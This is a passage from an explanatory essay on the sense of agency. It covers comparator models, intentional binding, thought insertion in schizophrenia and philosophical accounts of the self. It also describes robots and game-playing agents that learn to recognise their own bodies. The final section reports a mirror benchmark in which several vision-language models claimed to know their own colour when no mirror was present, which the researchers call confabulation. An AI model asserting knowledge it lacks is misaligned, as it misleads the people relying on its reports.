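| Something nudges her arm off its path, but she still presses the left switch and the light comes on | Failure | Match | Match |
| Her finger slips onto the right switch, which turns out to be the one for the porch | Failure | Failure | Match |

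If we asked Maria after the slip whether she had lit the porch, she could reasonably say yes, or say that it was an accident. Veillette makes the same point about experiments that ask people whether they controlled an action. It isn't clear which intention participants should compare the outcome with, so a participant whose answer differs from the experimenter's may not be mistaken about what they experienced.

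The third row resembles Fourneret and Jeannerod's 1998 drawing experiment, in which people moved their unseen hand at an angle to keep a line on a screen straight. After each attempt, the researchers asked them which way their hand had moved. Participants greatly underestimated its deviation and tended to report a direction close to the line's.

In Pacherie's terms, the line matched the participants' proximal intention, and their motor system dealt with the rest. This counts against the view that we know our movements in detail without observation, but Anscombe could reply that the participants knew they were drawing a straight line. It also suggests that people judge agency mainly at the level of what they are trying to do.

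Veillette cites an experiment by Lind and colleagues in which people said one word but heard themselves say another. They often failed to notice, and when the researchers asked them to repeat what they had said, some repeated the word they had heard. The feedback seems to have changed what they believed they had meant to say.

### Feeling that one meant it

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people feel they willed an action when they think of it just before it happens, the thought matches the action, and nothing else is an obvious cause. If so, an experimenter should be able to create the feeling by prompting someone to think of an action just before it happens.

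They tested this with 51 students, each paired with someone secretly working for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty objects. About every 30 seconds they stopped, and the student rated their own intention to stop, from 0 for simply letting it happen to 100 for fully intending it. Both wore headphones, through which the student occasionally heard words.

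On some trials, the accomplice had instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Ratings averaged about 60 when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop, but only about 45 when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

A well-timed thought evidently made people more inclined to say they had intended the stop, but only by about 15 points, and they claimed a good deal of intention even when the timing was wrong. They also had their fingers on the board throughout, and with two people steering, nobody could feel exactly who had stopped it, so some of the claims may have been reasonable guesses. The results certainly don't show that intentions never cause actions, although Wegner went on to argue that conscious will is an illusion.

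### Does time shrink between an action and its effect?

Asking people whether they did something is awkward when the answer is obvious, so many researchers use an indirect measure. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key while watching a fast-moving clock hand. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. In separate blocks, participants reported where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with reports for key presses that produced no tone and for tones that came by themselves.

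They also ran a condition in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the participant's finger twitch before the tone. The average shifts were:

| What moved the finger | Shift of the movement | Shift of the tone | Apparent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| The magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |

The last column comes from applying both shifts to the real interval of 250 ms. For a voluntary press, that gives 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 ms. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening *intentional binding*, and it became a popular measure of the sense of agency because people don't have to say anything about agency.

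One objection is that binding reflects a belief about causation, whether or not there is an intention. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that binding also occurs when a machine presses the button that causes the effect. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found about as much binding when people only watched a hand press a button in virtual reality as when they pressed it themselves.

Timing may also explain part of the effect. Someone who presses a key knows when to expect the tone, but a magnetic pulse or a tone on its own comes as a surprise. Gethin Hughes, Andrea Desantis and Florian Waszak argued in 2013 that many experiments had not separated the effects of intending an action from those of being able to predict or control when something happens.

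Defenders of binding can cite a meta-analysis, mentioned in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that found binding for other people's actions but significantly weaker binding than for one's own. Other experiments found less binding when somebody ordered the participant to act, although the participant's key press still caused the outcome. Causation therefore doesn't fully explain binding, but coercion may also change how closely people attend to the clock. Binding seems to measure a perceived causal link, which one's own voluntary action can strengthen, so it is a poor test of whether somebody had an intention.

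### Do the measures agree?

If ratings, binding and the weakening of self-produced sensations all measured one sense of agency, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich tested this in 2014 and found no reliable correlation between any two of the three measures. Veillette describes several other studies in which the brain's reduced response to a self-produced stimulus did not correspond to whether people felt they had caused it.

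Low correlations could partly reflect noisy tasks, but Pacherie's levels of intention give another reason to expect them. A measure of timing, a rating of control over a tone and a questionnaire about one's life need not concern the same intention. Veillette compared people's performance on sensorimotor tasks with their general beliefs about their own agency. The two were related, but the relation was mediated by how well people could judge their own performance. This suggests that information about movement influences people's beliefs about themselves mainly when they have conscious access to it.

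In another of Veillette's experiments, electrical stimulation of the muscles moved people just before they would have moved themselves. The researchers could reliably get people to say they had caused the movement by adjusting the timing of the stimulation. Christensen and Grünbaum's mechanical hand almost never had this effect. One difference is that many of their participants were trying to keep still, whereas Veillette's were about to make the same movement that the stimulation produced. Intending a movement may therefore make people more likely to say they caused it, as long as the timing and the feeling are right.

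### The "Active Self"

The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that the feeling of being the author of one's decisions comes from a concept the brain builds to explain itself. The brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next, including its own thoughts.

Byrnes distinguishes an action plan, A, from S(A), the self-reflective thought of having that plan in mind. If a person finds S(A) appealing, A often follows a fraction of a second later, and they act. The brain learns this sequence as a familiar pattern, which we call deciding to do A. When somebody blurts out a secret, A occurs without S(A), and they say they didn't mean to.

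The brain also looks for a cause of these decisions. Byrnes suggests that it uses a concept it has learned from watching people and animals. I can't predict exactly how a mouse will run, but I can predict that it will get to the food, so I think of it as wanting the food and as having some inner source of surprises. My own ideas also come to me unpredictably but tend to serve certain ends, so I picture something in my head that wants those ends and makes the decisions. Byrnes calls this the *Active Self*. He thinks nothing in the brain really corresponds to it, though the thoughts and actions it is supposed to explain are real.

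This could explain Wegner and Wheatley's results. When I see a friend's head above a hill, I assume there is a body below it. Likewise, if a cursor stops on a swan and I remember thinking of swans, my brain may fill in a decision that I never made. An absorbed programmer may type a word without thinking about typing it, but will say afterwards that it was deliberate.

Byrnes's account also places some of a person's own behaviour outside the self. Someone trying to give up smoking might empty a bag, take a cigarette from the bottom and carefully put everything back. This takes planning and skill, and nobody else did it, yet the smoker may say "I wasn't myself". The smoker's motor system identifies the movements as self-produced, but they don't match the smoker's idea of what they want.

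The evidence for this account is still thin. It comes mainly from everyday introspection and from an experienced meditator who reported noticing an intention before each movement. Nobody has measured S(A) separately from A. But the proposed order of learning could be tested. If Byrnes is right, children should see others as wanting things before they see themselves that way. Many theories of the self-other distinction start from the opposite idea, that we use our representations of ourselves to understand other people.

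### Needed, useful or added afterwards?

Distinguishing self from world, in the sense of telling one's own actions from other events, does not require intentions. The command that makes a cricket sing also dampens its hearing, and a newborn reacts differently to its own touch, without any sign that either forms an intention in the ordinary sense.

The claim is more plausible if it covers only what people recognise as their own actions. They disown the twitch from a magnetic pulse, even though it comes from their own motor cortex. But they accept as their own many things they did without thinking, such as scratching an itch. Somebody could reply that scratching involves one of Searle's intentions in action, because every voluntary movement does. The intention then becomes whatever makes a movement voluntary, which might be a simple motor signal. Intentions are much harder to replace at the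 higher levels. Maria could not learn from any motor signal whether she lit the porch for her guests or to scare off a burglar, and a step to the left is not a feint without an intention to deceive.

Many of the experiments fit the more modest view that an intention is one cue among several. If so, it should matter most when the other cues are poor, and the results roughly fit this. A suggested thought changed people's judgements when two people shared a mouse, but preparing to lift a finger seldom made people claim a movement that a device had clearly made for them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed and asked different questions. Researchers could test the view better by varying both the intention and the quality of the feedback in one experiment, after predicting how much each should count.

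Others think that people work out their intentions after the event. In studies of *choice blindness*, people choose one item, receive another and fail to notice the switch, which some researchers take as a sign that people make up their intentions afterwards. The speakers who repeated a word they had never said also seem to support this. But Veillette points out that later events can influence a judgement without fully determining it. In Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, a word that came one second after the stop had little effect, so even if people inferred their intention late, they inferred it from a thought they had already had.

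An experiment by James Moore and Haggard, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found both processes in one task. When a key press was likely to produce a tone, the press seemed to happen later even on trials without a tone, so the shift must have come from a prediction. When a tone was less likely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded, which means that the tone affected when the earlier key press seemed to have happened.

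People sometimes announce what they are going to do. If I say that I'm going to the kitchen and then go there, I can't have inferred the intention from the walk. Someone who believes that all intentions are stories told afterwards could argue that a reference value guides the hand and the person merely describes it later. This would explain how people correct movements that they know nothing about, but not how they announce an action before doing it.

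## Mistakes about whose action or thought it is

Some people with schizophrenia watch their own hand pick up a pen and are sure somebody else is moving it. Psychiatrists call this a *delusion of control*. In *thought insertion*, a person believes that someone else put a thought in their mind. They may blame a particular person, and the thoughts may keep returning to one theme. Thought insertion often comes in short episodes and affects only some of a person's thoughts, so these people haven't entirely lost the distinction between self and other.

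In 1992, Chris Frith proposed that both mistakes come from a fault in the mechanism that compares predictions with results. Suppose the brain sends a normal command to pick up the pen but fails to predict the movement properly. The hand picks up the pen, but the movement comes as a surprise, much as it would if a doctor lifted the arm. Frith argued that a thought could surprise its thinker in the same way.

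### Self-produced touch

If Frith was right, people with these symptoms should discount the effects of their own movements less than others do. *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* mentions a report that people with schizophrenia can tickle themselves. In a 2000 study by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, patients who heard voices or felt controlled rated their own touch about as tickly as the experimenter's. Patients without those symptoms found their own touch less tickly than the experimenter's, as healthy people do.

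Ratings of ticklishness are subjective, so in *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia*, Shergill and colleagues used a task with a measurable result. A motor pressed on the participant's left index finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force. Healthy people press too hard when they do this directly with their other hand, because their own push feels weaker than it is. They are more accurate when they control the motor with a joystick, probably because the brain doesn't predict touch from such an unusual movement.

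Shergill and colleagues tested 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 healthy volunteers and found significantly less attenuation in the patients. Weaker attenuation makes a person's direct presses more accurate, as *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* explains. Inattention can't easily explain why the patients did better, because it usually makes people worse at a task. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* reports a similar link in people without a diagnosis, which suggests that medication isn't the whole explanation either.

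The results for ordinary touch are mixed. Salamone, Enmalm and colleagues (2025), in *Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels*, compared 35 people with psychotic disorders and 35 without. While participants stroked their own forearm or an experimenter stroked it, the researchers pressed fine filaments against the same arm to find the lightest touch the participant could feel. Between the two kinds of stroking, this threshold and the timing of the nerve response in the spinal cord both differed less in patients than in the other participants. Both findings came from exploratory comparisons. In the brain scans, the groups did not detectably differ in how responses to self-touch compared with responses to the experimenter's touch.

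Participants in the force-matching task didn't have to say who was pressing on their finger, so weak attenuation doesn't show that patients mistake their own touch for somebody else's. Experiments with voices resemble the delusion more closely. In one, people read words aloud and heard their own voice mildly distorted, and patients with schizophrenia were more likely than healthy people to misattribute it.

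### Inner speech

The brain normally responds less to a person's own voice than to a recording of it. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) reports that over a dozen studies have found a smaller reduction in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of psychosis. But a thought makes no sound, so it isn't obvious what the brain would predict or attenuate. *Inner Speech* describes this difficulty for words that people say silently to themselves. One suggestion is that inner speech is a minimal form of speech that the brain has already attenuated. Another is that the inner speech we experience is the forward model's prediction itself.

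Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, avoided the problem by playing a sound. Participants watched a line move across a screen. When it reached a mark, they silently said "ba" or "bi", and at the same moment heard a man say one of these syllables. In healthy people, the N1, the brain's early response to a sound, was smaller when the two syllables matched.

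In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 patients who didn't, and 43 healthy people. The numbers below are effect sizes, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people.

| Group | Matching syllable compared with just listening | Matching compared with mismatching syllable | Mismatching syllable compared with just listening |
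|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Smaller N1 (0.38) | Smaller N1 (0.33) | No clear difference |
| Patients who heard voices | Larger N1 (0.41) | Larger N1 (0.34) | No clear difference |
| Patients who did not | No clear difference | Larger N1 (0.45) | Smaller N1 (0.43) |

In patients who heard voices, the healthy pattern was reversed. This suggests that something is wrong with how inner speech affects hearing, but a comparator that had stopped working should have left the response unchanged, not enlarged it. Whitford and colleagues had expected these patients to show no reduction. They had also expected the patients without voices to respond like healthy people, but those patients did not. The effects were also modest. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of the patients who heard voices would have had a smaller N1 to the matching syllable, as healthy people typically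 do.

A researcher named Patel raised another possible explanation, that preparing to say "ba" silently makes people expect to hear "ba". Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* with 70 students who read a syllable on a screen and had to remember it, but were not told to say it silently. The N1 was about the same whether or not the sound matched the syllable on the screen. This makes simple priming an unlikely explanation, although reading a syllable may create a weaker expectation than preparing to say it.

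The fault may also arise before any comparison. Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation dysfunction during inner speech*, found that a slow brain signal associated with preparing to act was abnormal in both groups of patients before they produced the syllable. Its pattern predicted whether a patient heard voices.

*A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, which predates these experiments, argued that earlier recordings didn't support the usual comparator account of inner speech. The newer experiments control the timing and content of the inner syllable more tightly, but they still measure the brain's response to a sound from headphones, and there is no such sound when someone hears a voice in a silent room. The experiments also don't test thought insertion, in which the foreign thought need not seem like a voice.

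### Can a mind predict its own thoughts?

In 1999, the philosopher John Campbell suggested that a comparator could check, outside awareness, whether a train of thought is going in the right direction, just as it checks whether a hand is heading for a cup.

In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch (2025) sets out Gallagher's objections to extending the comparator to thoughts. To predict that I will think "it's going to rain", I already have to think it. If the prediction were conscious, I would have every thought twice, which doesn't happen. Campbell avoids this problem by making the comparison unconscious, but Gallagher replies that the comparison would then be redundant, because we can keep our thoughts on track by paying attention to them. This reply is not very strong, since something may have to alert us that our thoughts have gone off track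 before we pay attention.

Gallagher's other objections are harder to answer. Someone else can move my arm, so it's useful to check who moved it, but my thoughts are mine by default. Many ordinary thoughts also come unprompted. An old address can come to mind without my predicting it, and I don't suspect anyone of putting it there. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen added that if the comparator had broken down, all of a patient's thoughts should seem foreign, not just a few on a particular theme.

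Lukitsch tries to meet these objections by changing what a prediction is. The usual comparator model separates the command from the prediction. In an *integral forward model*, the prediction is also the command, so predicting that my arm will rise also makes it rise. Predicting a thought is likewise part of thinking it. Someone who starts a sentence may have only a vague idea of how it will end, and the idea becomes more definite as the sentence continues. The vague idea is an early stage of the finished thought rather than a second copy of it, so nobody has the thought twice.

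On this account, the sense of agency comes from gradually reducing prediction errors, not from a single successful match. An unbidden thought produces an error at first, but the error disappears once the thinker makes sense of the thought, which usually happens soon. If the error persists, the thought seems inserted. To explain why it persists, Lukitsch borrows a suggestion from Paul Fletcher and Frith that the brain gives too much weight to errors it should ignore, and so revises correct predictions, which creates further errors. Because prediction occurs throughout the brain and not in one dedicated module, the fault can affect some thoughts and spare others.

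Lukitsch claims only that a single account of action and thought is possible, and presents no new data. The account also doesn't make clear what could count as an error. I can predict that my arm will rise and then find that someone is holding it down, but if predicting a thought is part of thinking it, there is no separate result to check. A thought might fail to fit what I was trying to think about, but so might a daydream. The theory would have to explain why errors of this kind disappear when people daydream but persist when thoughts seem inserted.

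### Why somebody else's, and not just odd?

A failed prediction is not enough by itself to cause a delusion. When my leg has gone to sleep, it doesn't move as I expect, but I don't conclude that someone else is moving it. In the tickling experiment, people didn't even notice the delays that made their own touch more ticklish.

Suppose a certain kind of error is 20 times as likely when somebody else controls my arm as when I do, and I start with odds of a million to one against outside control. A single error shortens those odds only to 50,000 to one against. Five independent errors would multiply the odds of outside control by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, making it about three times as likely as my own control. But one faulty forward model could cause all five errors, and then they are hardly better evidence than one. Persistent errors could lead to a delusion if the person counted each effect of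 a single fault as fresh evidence, or had trouble rejecting an unlikely explanation.

Even strong evidence that a movement had an outside cause isn't evidence that another agent caused it. Patients may infer an agent because the movements they disown are often too purposeful for a gust of wind or a muscle spasm. If a hand picks up a pen and writes a sensible sentence, somebody presumably meant it to, and a person who feels sure that they didn't will look for another agent. Similarly, a thought that makes sense seems to need a thinker. This explanation would fit Byrnes's proposal that the brain invents an agent to explain its own decisions. If it is right, patients should attribute aimless twitches to other people less often than purposeful movements, which could be tested.

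### The shopper and the sugar

All these explanations assume that people use evidence to work out who did or thought something. Some philosophers argue that evidence alone can't explain how people know this.

In 1968, Sydney Shoemaker argued that some ways of referring to oneself don't depend on identifying anyone. If I see a muddy coat in a mirror and think "my coat is muddy", I may be right that a coat is muddy but wrong that it is mine. But if I feel a headache, I can't be right that somebody has one and wrong about who it is. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*.

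Patients with thought insertion are troubled that a particular thought is in their own mind. In Gallagher's terms, they are right about ownership but wrong about agency. Their seeming mistake about whose thought it is is therefore not a counterexample to the immunity, which covers "I am aware of this thought" but not "I produced this thought".

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, connect this with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess, while the sugar leaked from a torn bag in his own cart. A description of the culprit would not have been enough. If Perry had learned that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making the mess, he might just have looked harder for a bearded philosopher. He needed to realise "I am the one making the mess". Perry called this use of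 "I" the *essential indexical*. An *indexical* is a word such as "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and where.

Perry can infer "I am making a mess" from "the bearded philosopher is making a mess" only if he already believes "I am the bearded philosopher". If he learned that from another description, he would have to know that this description was true of him too. Anderson and Perlis conclude that any such discovery requires a prior grasp of oneself.

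The same regress threatens a mind that identifies its body by finding which one obeys its commands. Someone might notice that cursor A follows certain commands and conclude "A is mine". That conclusion follows only if they already treat the commands as their own. They could check the commands against something else, such as a feeling of effort, but then they would have to know that the effort was theirs. At some point they must treat something as their own without first identifying it as theirs.

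### Using a command without calling it mine

Anderson and Perlis reply with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. Its program contains a rule that a leaking robot needs repair, and a routine for finding that robot and towing it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 stores the belief "I am leaking oil", it will look for a robot called "I" and fail to find one. Suppose the programmers add an exception that makes JP-B4 drive to the repair shop if the leaking robot is called "JP-B4". If it then stores the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil", it will drive itself there. Its own name now does what "I" did for Perry, because the program connects that name directly to the robot's wheels.

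This stops the regress, because how a system is built can determine which commands it uses. A cricket doesn't have to work out whose song command has reached its hearing circuits, since no other cricket's command can get there. Similarly, a comparator can use a command to predict a movement without representing the command as "mine".

Labels become necessary when information from several agents is mixed together. Anderson and Perlis imagine rescue robots that share all their perceptions and beliefs. One sees a train coming towards it and needs to run, while another needs to keep still to avoid a tiger. Unless each belief is labelled with the robot it concerns, the robot facing the train may stand still because of the tiger near the other robot.

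The robot shows how a system can act correctly on information about itself, but it may not explain what Perry learned. A thermostat's sensor also affects the right heater without a label, and nobody thinks the thermostat has discovered anything about itself. Anderson and Perlis go further by giving the robot a name that it can combine with many kinds of information, but one could still ask what makes using this name a way of thinking about oneself.

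### Ismael on where the self is

In *What Am I?*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael approaches the problem through a story by Daniel Dennett. Surgeons put Dennett's brain in a vat in Houston and connect it by radio to his body, which goes underwater to a sunken submarine. The body is lost, and Dennett later wakes up with a new one. Sitting in front of the vat, he tries to think "Here I am, suspended in a bubbling fluid", but he can't make himself believe it. He knows where each brain and body is, but he can't say where he is.

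According to Ismael, people regard a body as theirs because they perceive the world from its position and it carries out their will. They don't first pick out a body as their own and then claim the experiences that go with it. The brain works out the body's position and what the world is like at the same time. When someone walks round a table, for example, the brain has to separate the shape of the table from the person's changing position, because both affect how the table looks. Ideas of self and world therefore develop together.

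*On Being Someone* (Ismael, 2014) extends this to decisions by comparing a mind to a jury. Each juror has opinions, but the jury has none until the jurors agree on a verdict, which then belongs to the jury as a whole. Similarly, the "I" that decides is the point of view that results when a mind combines its information and settles what to do, so it doesn't need to exist beforehand. People also don't have to discover whose decision they have made. Someone who decides to raise an arm is making up their mind, as a jury does by giving its verdict, rather than reporting a fact about themselves.

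This account explains why people seldom ask "whose decision was that?", but it makes thought insertion harder to understand. Ismael distinguishes affirming a judgement from reporting one, so a patient might report an inserted thought without affirming it. But people can do the same with a tune stuck in their head, and they don't usually think that someone put it there. A jury can check a list of its members to find out whether a stranger has joined the discussion, but a mind has no such list, so some evidence has to make a thought seem to come from outside.

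A failed prediction could be evidence about who produced an action or thought, but it counts as evidence about me only because the comparator receives my commands and my sensations. The way my body and brain are connected ensures this before I have any idea of myself.

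## Robots and game-playing agents that must find themselves

A robot's joint sensors measure only its own joints, so a program with no concept of a self can use them to look for the robot's body in a camera image. Roboticists have built such programs since the early 2000s.

### Early robots

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) worked with Nico, a humanoid robot with an arm and head modelled on a one-year-old's. Nico moved its arm to a random position about every five seconds. For each object in view, the program compared three explanations: the object was inanimate, it was Nico's own arm, or it was another person. An inanimate object would seem to move only occasionally, because of noise in the image or because someone dropped it. Nico's arm would move when its motors ran. The model of another person was a copy of the model of Nico's arm,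 except that the program could not observe the motor signal and had to infer it.

The program began with every probability set to 0.5. After four minutes of observing the arm, it estimated the chance of seeing Nico's arm move at 0.73 when the motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. The figure for inanimate objects was 0.02.

Suppose a new object moves while Nico's motors are running. If a person is equally likely to be moving or still, the program detects movement from a person with probability (0.73 + 0.11)/2 = 0.42. The object's movement favours "self" over "another person" by 0.73/0.42, or about 1.7 to 1. If the object moves while the motors are still, the evidence favours "another person" by almost 4 to 1. The program makes about nine observations a second, so one sweep of the arm usually provides enough evidence to classify the object.

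The algorithm classified Nico's mirror image as "self" in all 20 repetitions, although it had learned without a mirror. It also classified Gold, who sat still, drank water and juggled, as another person. Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*. Gold and Scassellati concluded that recognising oneself in a mirror can happen without social understanding. But Nico completed only part of the usual mirror test, in which an animal uses the mirror to find a mark on its own face.

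*Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) reports that a 2009 version of this method still worked when a person tried to mimic the robot. Stoytchev's own method relies on timing. A robot arm with six coloured markers made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes, while a program measured how long after each command something began to move. The usual delay was about 1.03 seconds. The program then counted a movement as a response if it began between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command.

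For each marker, the program calculated the share of commands that led to a response and the share of the marker's movements that were responses. It classified a marker as "self" if both shares exceeded 0.75. The shoulder markers failed at first because many commands moved only the elbow or wrist, so Stoytchev calculated the first share separately for each combination of joints. When a video showed a second arm moving independently, the robot's own markers scored at least 0.90 on both measures and the other arm's at most 0.23.

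Stoytchev also made a video in which the second arm copied the first arm's movements 0.66 seconds later. If the program still had to learn the robot's delay, it mixed up the two arms' movements and estimated the delay at 1.36 seconds. A window around that value would miss many of the robot's own movements and accept many of the second arm's. But if the program already knew the delay, the second arm was the easiest distractor to exclude, because it nearly always moved too late.

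### A humanoid that matches its joints to a silhouette

These robots used little more than whether and when something moved. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, used posture instead. Their robot has 29 joints and stands in front of a fixed camera. An existing image program cuts two silhouettes out of each picture, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. The system receives the robot's joint angles and the direction it faces, but no description of its body and no label identifying its silhouette.

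One neural network turns the joint readings into a list of 16 numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. To get a matching score, s, for a silhouette, the system multiplies its list by the joint-reading list entry by entry and adds up the products. It then picks the silhouette with the higher score. At first these scores are meaningless, so the networks have to learn what the robot looks like in each posture, without labels showing which silhouette is the robot's.

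The networks learn by *contrastive training*, which rewards a network for matching things that belong together and separating things that don't. The readings from one moment match one of the silhouettes from that moment, but they usually match silhouettes from other moments badly, because the robot has moved. Chen and colleagues therefore train the networks on 32 moments at a time, and the networks must match each set of readings to its own moment.

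Within each moment, the system first gives the two silhouettes weights that depend on their scores:

weight of silhouette 1 = exp(s₁/0.003) / [exp(s₁/0.003) + exp(s₂/0.003)]

If the scores are 0.50 and 0.49, the better match gets about 97% of the weight. The system blends the two lists in these proportions, which leaves one list for each moment. It then calculates the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

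loss for moment i = −log [exp(mᵢᵢ/0.01) / Σⱼ exp(mᵢⱼ/0.01)]

Here mᵢⱼ is the match between the readings from moment i and the blended list from moment j, and the sum runs over all 32 moments. The loss is small only if the readings match the blended list from their own moment much better than the other 31 lists.

Suppose the robot has its left arm raised while a person beside it stands with their hands in their pockets. The robot's silhouette can help the system find the right moment, but the person's can't because it carries no information about the robot's arm. Training therefore shifts the weight towards the robot, although nobody has marked it as the right answer.

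Chen and colleagues tested the system on 25,667 real frames with a person and 9,000 simulated frames with an identical robot, all kept separate from the training frames. They compared it with a version that weighted both silhouettes equally and with four general vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| System | Beside a person | Beside an identical robot |
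|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same system with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

The result beside a person could partly reflect appearance, since the system might learn to prefer robot-shaped silhouettes. The test with an identical robot rules this out, but only in simulation. The 99.69% accuracy comes from the best settings Chen and colleagues tried. Accuracy was 75% with lists of 8 numbers instead of 16, and 93% with lists of 32.

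The comparison with the vision-language models is less informative. They had no training for this task, whereas the winning system had trained on thousands of frames of the same robot. Two of them scored below 50% even when the robot appeared beside a person, where knowing what a robot looks like should be enough, so they may have had trouble with the question format.

Another robot that copied the first one's movements would be a harder test. The system processes each moment separately and ignores a silhouette's position and size, so it could not distinguish two identical robots in the same posture and facing the same way. Stoytchev's program could use timing to rule out a copier that moved late, but this system keeps no record of when anything moved. It must also choose one of the two silhouettes, so it would still select one as the robot even if the robot had left the picture.

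The system uses only correspondence, not intention. Its readings give the positions of the joints regardless of what moved them. If somebody lifted the robot's arm, the readings would still match the right silhouette, so the robot would find its body without detecting that somebody else had caused the movement. In Gallagher's terms, the system solves a problem of ownership but does not address agency.

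### What happens to a body model when the robot picks the wrong body

Once the system has chosen a silhouette for each moment, another network uses these choices to learn which parts of space the robot's body fills in any posture. The system can pick out the robot before it has this model because it matches joint readings to silhouettes. If recognition required the model, the process would be circular, since the robot would have to know which body to study in order to learn the model.

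Chen and colleagues measured how much this body model depends on correct choices by swapping some of the robot's silhouettes for the other figure's. The overlap in the table is the region shared by the predicted and true bodies divided by the region covered by either, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Share of correct silhouettes | Overlap with the true body |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
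| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With the system's own choices, the overlap was also 0.902. When one silhouette in ten was wrong, the model still had roughly the right shape but included a faint extra body where the other figure stood. With more errors, the model no longer separated the two. These errors were random swaps of silhouettes, however. A system that made the same mistake every time, such as always choosing a particular person, might learn a clear model of the wrong body.

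Using the learned model, the robot touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, where success meant bringing the centre of its hand within 100 mm. It succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts when it had to reach through a hole in a board. The robot had a goal in these tasks, but it had already identified its body without one.

### Finding one's figure in a game

A video game provides no joint readings to match with a figure on the screen. In a working paper that preceded *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues describe a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a place and time, tagged as the agent taking actions. In their games, the player must work out which of several candidates to tag.

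*Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, published in August 2023, found that well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms fell far short of human players, who played nearly optimally. These algorithms, which train neural networks by trial and error to get high scores, excel at much more complex games. The paper suggests that people's ability to find themselves helps them adapt to new settings.

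A program told what to compare could find its figure by updating its odds after each button press, as in the example of the two dots, but the learning algorithms had to discover this strategy from their scores. In many ordinary games, the player's figure always looks the same or starts in the same place, so an algorithm can do well without learning to search for it. This may explain the gap, but the general result doesn't show that it does.

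Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these games with newer agents, so the finding applies to the standard algorithms of 2023 and may not hold for today's systems.

### Vision-language models in front of a mirror

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, May 2026) tests a related ability. A vision-language model controls a simulated humanoid that can't see its own body directly. The model can move the humanoid forwards or backwards, turn it by 30 degrees, or end the episode. It has 100 steps to find out the humanoid's colour from a mirror, walk to the one of three cubes that has the same colour, and choose it.

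The task had four versions. One had a mirror and another did not. A third had a mirror, but the instructions falsely told the model that it was a robot of another colour. In the fourth, between one and six other robots moved around the room. Eight models played 21 episodes of each version, so guessing every time would give about seven successes.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour in instructions | Other robots | Claimed a colour with no mirror |
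|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

With a mirror, success rates ranged from 0.905 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.095 for Ministral 3 14B. A model could score low by running out of time as well as by mistaking its colour. Ministral ended only three of its 21 episodes in time, and it was right in two of them.

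Without a mirror, every model claimed to know its colour in at least some episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in all of them. Ziliotto and colleagues call such claims confabulation. But the instructions still told the models to use "mirror evidence", which implied that there was some. Claude's 11 correct choices might be luck, since if eight models guessed, one of them could easily do that well.

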